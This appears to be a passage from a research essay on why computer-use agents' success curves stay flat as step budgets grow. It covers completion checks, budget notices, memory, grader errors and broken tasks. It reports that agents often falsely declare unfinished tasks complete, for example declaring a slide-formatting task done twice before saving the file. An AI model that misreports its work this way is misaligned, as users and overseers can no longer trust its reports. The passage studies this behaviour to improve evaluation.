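Agent D ended 65 of its 70 failed runs itself, and all 65 lower its upper bound. Some of these failures may be easy to repair. In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to turn a presentation's slide numbers red. It changed one master slide, which sets the design for a group of slides, and declared the task done. The completion check rejected this because the number on the screen was still grey and the file wasn't saved. The agent then looked up instructions, found a second master slide, changed that too and declared the task done again. The check rejected this because the file still wasn't saved. The agent then saved the file and passed.

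Without the check, this run would have been a self-ended failure, which no step budget could have prevented. If a similar check kept 20 of agent D's self-ended failures going, the upper bound would rise from 35% to as much as 55% with the same model and step cap.

Aggarwal and colleagues tried this on the much longer tasks of CUA-World-Long. Whenever Gemini 3 Flash ended a run, a second agent looked at all the screenshots and decided whether the task was complete. If it wasn't, the second agent explained what was missing and the first agent continued. The researchers hid the first agent's reasoning from the second because they had found that reading it biased the second agent's judgement.

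Success rose from 23 to 28 of 200 tasks (11.5% to 14.0%) under the same 2,000-step cap. If these were fresh runs, a net gain of five tasks isn't enough to rule out chance. But the gain fits the results from VLAA-GUI, where the completion check added 1.4 to 2.9 points at 100 steps.

Those gains are small considering how many failures end with a false claim of success. Even with VLAA-GUI's check, such claims ended 92% of Sonnet 4.6's failures and 86% of Gemini 3 Flash's at 100 steps. One reason for the small gains is that the check misses many unfinished tasks. Another is that a false claim often comes after an earlier mistake, and preventing the agent from stopping doesn't help if it can't find that mistake. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest decisive error in 122 genuine failures on five benchmarks. Stopping too soon was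 that error in only eight of them. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times without the screen changing.

Asking the agent to check its work may do little. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, the share of runs in which the agent checked its answer against reference data rose only from 19% to 22% when the prompt required it. Giving the agent a tool that scored its answer roughly tripled that share. The tool also raised scores, but it had access to the correct solution, which a user's agent wouldn't have.

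These checks add model calls that don't count toward the step cap. On a sample of 60 OSWorld tasks, adding the completion check to a basic version of VLAA-GUI raised the average number of actions per task from 16.8 to 27.3 and the average number of model calls from 28.4 to at least 89.

### Agents that don't know what budget they have

An agent that doesn't know it has 200 steps may stop as early as it would with 100. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, using agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The agents had separate budgets for searches and opening pages. A plain agent received no information about them. A second version received advice at the start on how to use large and small budgets, then a count of used and remaining calls after every result.

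On the 1,266 questions of the BrowseComp benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these results:

| Agent | Budget for each tool | Correct answers | Searches per question | Pages opened per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 |
| With budget notice | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| With budget notice | 100 | 14.6% | – | – |

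When the budget rose from 30 to 100 calls per tool, the agent that wasn't told its budget averaged less than half an extra search per question. An evaluator would see almost no runs hitting the cap and nearly flat success, which looks just like a capability limit. But telling the same models their budget of 100 calls per tool raised scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

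With a budget of 10, the notice raised accuracy by 2.5 points with barely any extra searches, so the agent must have used its calls better. The advice at the start could explain some of that gain. Between budgets of 10 and 100, the agent with the notice gained 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the plain agent. Liu and colleagues report that at larger budgets the plain agent levelled off while the agent with the notice kept improving.

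They also tried refusing to let the agent finish. Whenever it proposed an answer, they told it that it had budget left and should keep looking. The plain agent's results improved but eventually levelled off as well.

A more elaborate system planned around the remaining budget, checked its answers and started again if a line of search failed. It scored 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same 100 calls per tool, nearly twice the plain agent's score. Part of that gain came from making several attempts and choosing the best answer, since the system scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check.

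These were web search agents with 2025 models, and newer models or desktop agents may react differently. But a strong model doesn't necessarily manage its budget well. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict at every step how much more budget they would need. The correlation between an agent's strength and the quality of its predictions was only about 0.35.

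The wording of a budget notice can also change what the agent does in each step. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses different prompts for step budgets and request budgets. Agents with a step budget read that a whole block of code counts as one step, so they should combine several requests to an app in one block. Agents with a request budget read that combining requests saves nothing. An evaluator who announces a step budget should therefore count actions as well as steps.

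### Agents that lose earlier information

Many harnesses delete old screenshots, so at step 150 an agent may no longer see a price it read at step 20. It can then spend its extra steps finding the price again. Keeping every screenshot causes a different problem, because many show windows that have since changed.

With its usual three screenshots, openJiuwen scored 89.5% on the 93 tasks that involve several applications. It scored 82.9% with only the latest screenshot and 84.0% with all of them. But both of these versions also lacked the budget notice and other signals, so we can't attribute the lower scores to memory alone. The two versions differed only in memory, and the 1.1-point gap between them could easily be chance. A version with three screenshots and no signals would have separated the effect of memory from that of the signals.

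Even with every screenshot included, no request exceeded the model's limits. So the experiment didn't test what happens when a long history no longer fits in the context window, the amount of text and images a model can take in at once.

Aggarwal and colleagues noticed a similar problem in the Claude agents that built the software environments for their benchmark. After hundreds of thousands of tokens (the units in which models process text), these agents often declared the job finished when requirements were still missing. When the researchers told the agents to reread the guidelines and checklists and complete whatever they had skipped, the agents fixed many of the omissions. The researchers suspect that the long history made the agents lose track. But the reminder also told the agents to keep working, which alone might have led them to fix the omissions.

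This evidence suggests that poor memory can waste steps, but it doesn't show how much poor memory flattens a budget curve. An evaluator could test this by pausing runs at step 100 and continuing each one twice, once with the harness's usual history and once with an accurate summary of everything the agent has learned. If more runs succeed by step 200 with the summary, poor memory was part of the reason the curve was flat.

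### Wrong verdicts and broken tasks

A curve can also look flat because the grader rejects work that the agent completed. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 23 of those verdicts wrong (15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of the 23 runs the agent had completed the task, and in the other 7 the task was broken. The evidence was unclear in another 5 runs.

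The error rate varied by benchmark. OSWorld-Verified had 10 wrong verdicts in 57 runs, even though XLANG Lab had already repaired many of its tasks. One task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on a business platform, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs.

Reviewers didn't always agree on whether the graders were wrong. Two AI models and two groups of people judged the same 104 runs, which included every run on which the AI models disagreed. The share of the graders' verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Dong and colleagues reviewed only runs graded as failures, so their audit can't measure how often graders pass unfinished work.

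If graders rejected finished work in 10.7% of agent D's 70 failures, the same rate as in this sample, the agent completed about seven more tasks than its score shows. Its true success rate would then be about 37%, above its supposed upper bound of 35%. If it completed those tasks before step 100, the true curve is higher than the measured one but still flat. If it completed them between steps 100 and 200, the true curve rose over those steps even though the measured one stayed flat.

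Errors spread evenly across tasks can't hide a large gain. If a grader rejects one correct result in ten, a true ten-point gain still appears as nine points. Broken tasks matter most when an agent is close to the top of the benchmark. If 8 of 100 tasks are impossible to pass, an agent that has completed 90 can gain only two more, while one that has completed 20 can gain 72. Broken tasks therefore probably don't explain why Qwen-3.5-9B stays flat at 1.3% on Odysseys, but they could plausibly explain why an agent levels off at 90%.

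The simplest way to check whether a task is broken is to replay a known solution. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which diagnoses failures in automatically graded environments, did this for nine environments that every tested agent had failed, and each accepted its known solution. It classified 95.0% of 940 failures as substantive and 3.1% as harness faults. But six of 20 randomly sampled environments had either a wrong expected answer or unclear format requirements.

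Finding wrongly rejected work requires examining the runs more closely. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has reviewers mark whether the task was complete at any point before the agent stopped. This separates an agent that never did the work from one that did it but gave its answer in the wrong format. Reviewers also need screenshots. Dong and colleagues' two AI judges found 14 and 10 cases of wrongly rejected work with screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them.

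### Extensions that are too short

A curve may also be flat because the tasks need more steps than either cap allows, as probably happened when Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing between 50 and 100 steps on CUA-World-Long. This is a serious possibility whenever many runs reach the new cap, but only five of agent D's runs did, so it can't explain much of that agent's result.

A curve can be flat because every cap tested is too low for the agent to finish, which an evaluator can check by comparing the caps with the length of a known solution. If the shortest solution takes L steps and the agent usually takes r times as many, it needs about rL steps. An agent that takes twice as many steps as necessary would need about 120 steps for a task with a 60-step solution, so it would fail at caps of 50 and 100, and the curve would be flat until about step 120. The evaluator can estimate r from tasks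 the agent has completed, although r is probably higher on harder tasks.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on maintaining the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, requires that a known solution and the grader run reliably within the benchmark's budget. This is a sensible minimum, but a cap that barely fits an expert's solution leaves an agent no room to explore or recover from a mistake. Some of the benchmark's tasks also hit memory or disk limits, which extra steps wouldn't fix.

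### Which explanations change the conclusion?

If the harness, early stopping, missing instructions or poor memory caused the failures, more steps alone still don't help this agent. But "capability" then describes the model and its harness together, and the model may be able to do the tasks in another setup. Wrong verdicts and step extensions that are too short are more serious problems, because the true curve may rise. A hidden budget is an intermediate case, because the flat result holds for an agent that doesn't know its cap, but an agent that is told about a larger budget may do better.

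| Possible cause | What happens to the flat result | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | Stands for this agent, but not necessarily for the model | Run the same model in another harness under both caps |
| Early stopping | Stands for this agent, but not necessarily for the model | Have the same model check each claim of success in a separate call, and resume the runs it rejects |
| Missing instructions | Stands for this agent, but not necessarily for the model | Add instructions for the software and repeat both caps |
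| Poor memory | Stands for this agent, but not necessarily for the model | Continue the same runs with different histories |
| Hidden budget | Stands only if the agent doesn't know its cap | Run both caps with and without a count of remaining steps |
| Wrong verdicts | May be false | Have people review failed runs at both caps, with screenshots |
| Broken tasks | Says nothing about ability on those tasks | Replay a known solution, and remove tasks that reject it |
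| Short extension | May be false at larger caps | Compare the cap with the length of a known solution, then test a much larger cap |

Reviewing verdicts and replaying solutions require no new agent runs, so evaluators should do both before testing other harnesses. If the model reliably completes the tasks in one new harness without help from a stronger model, it has the ability. Failure in several harnesses makes a limit in the model more likely but doesn't prove it, because the model might still succeed in another.
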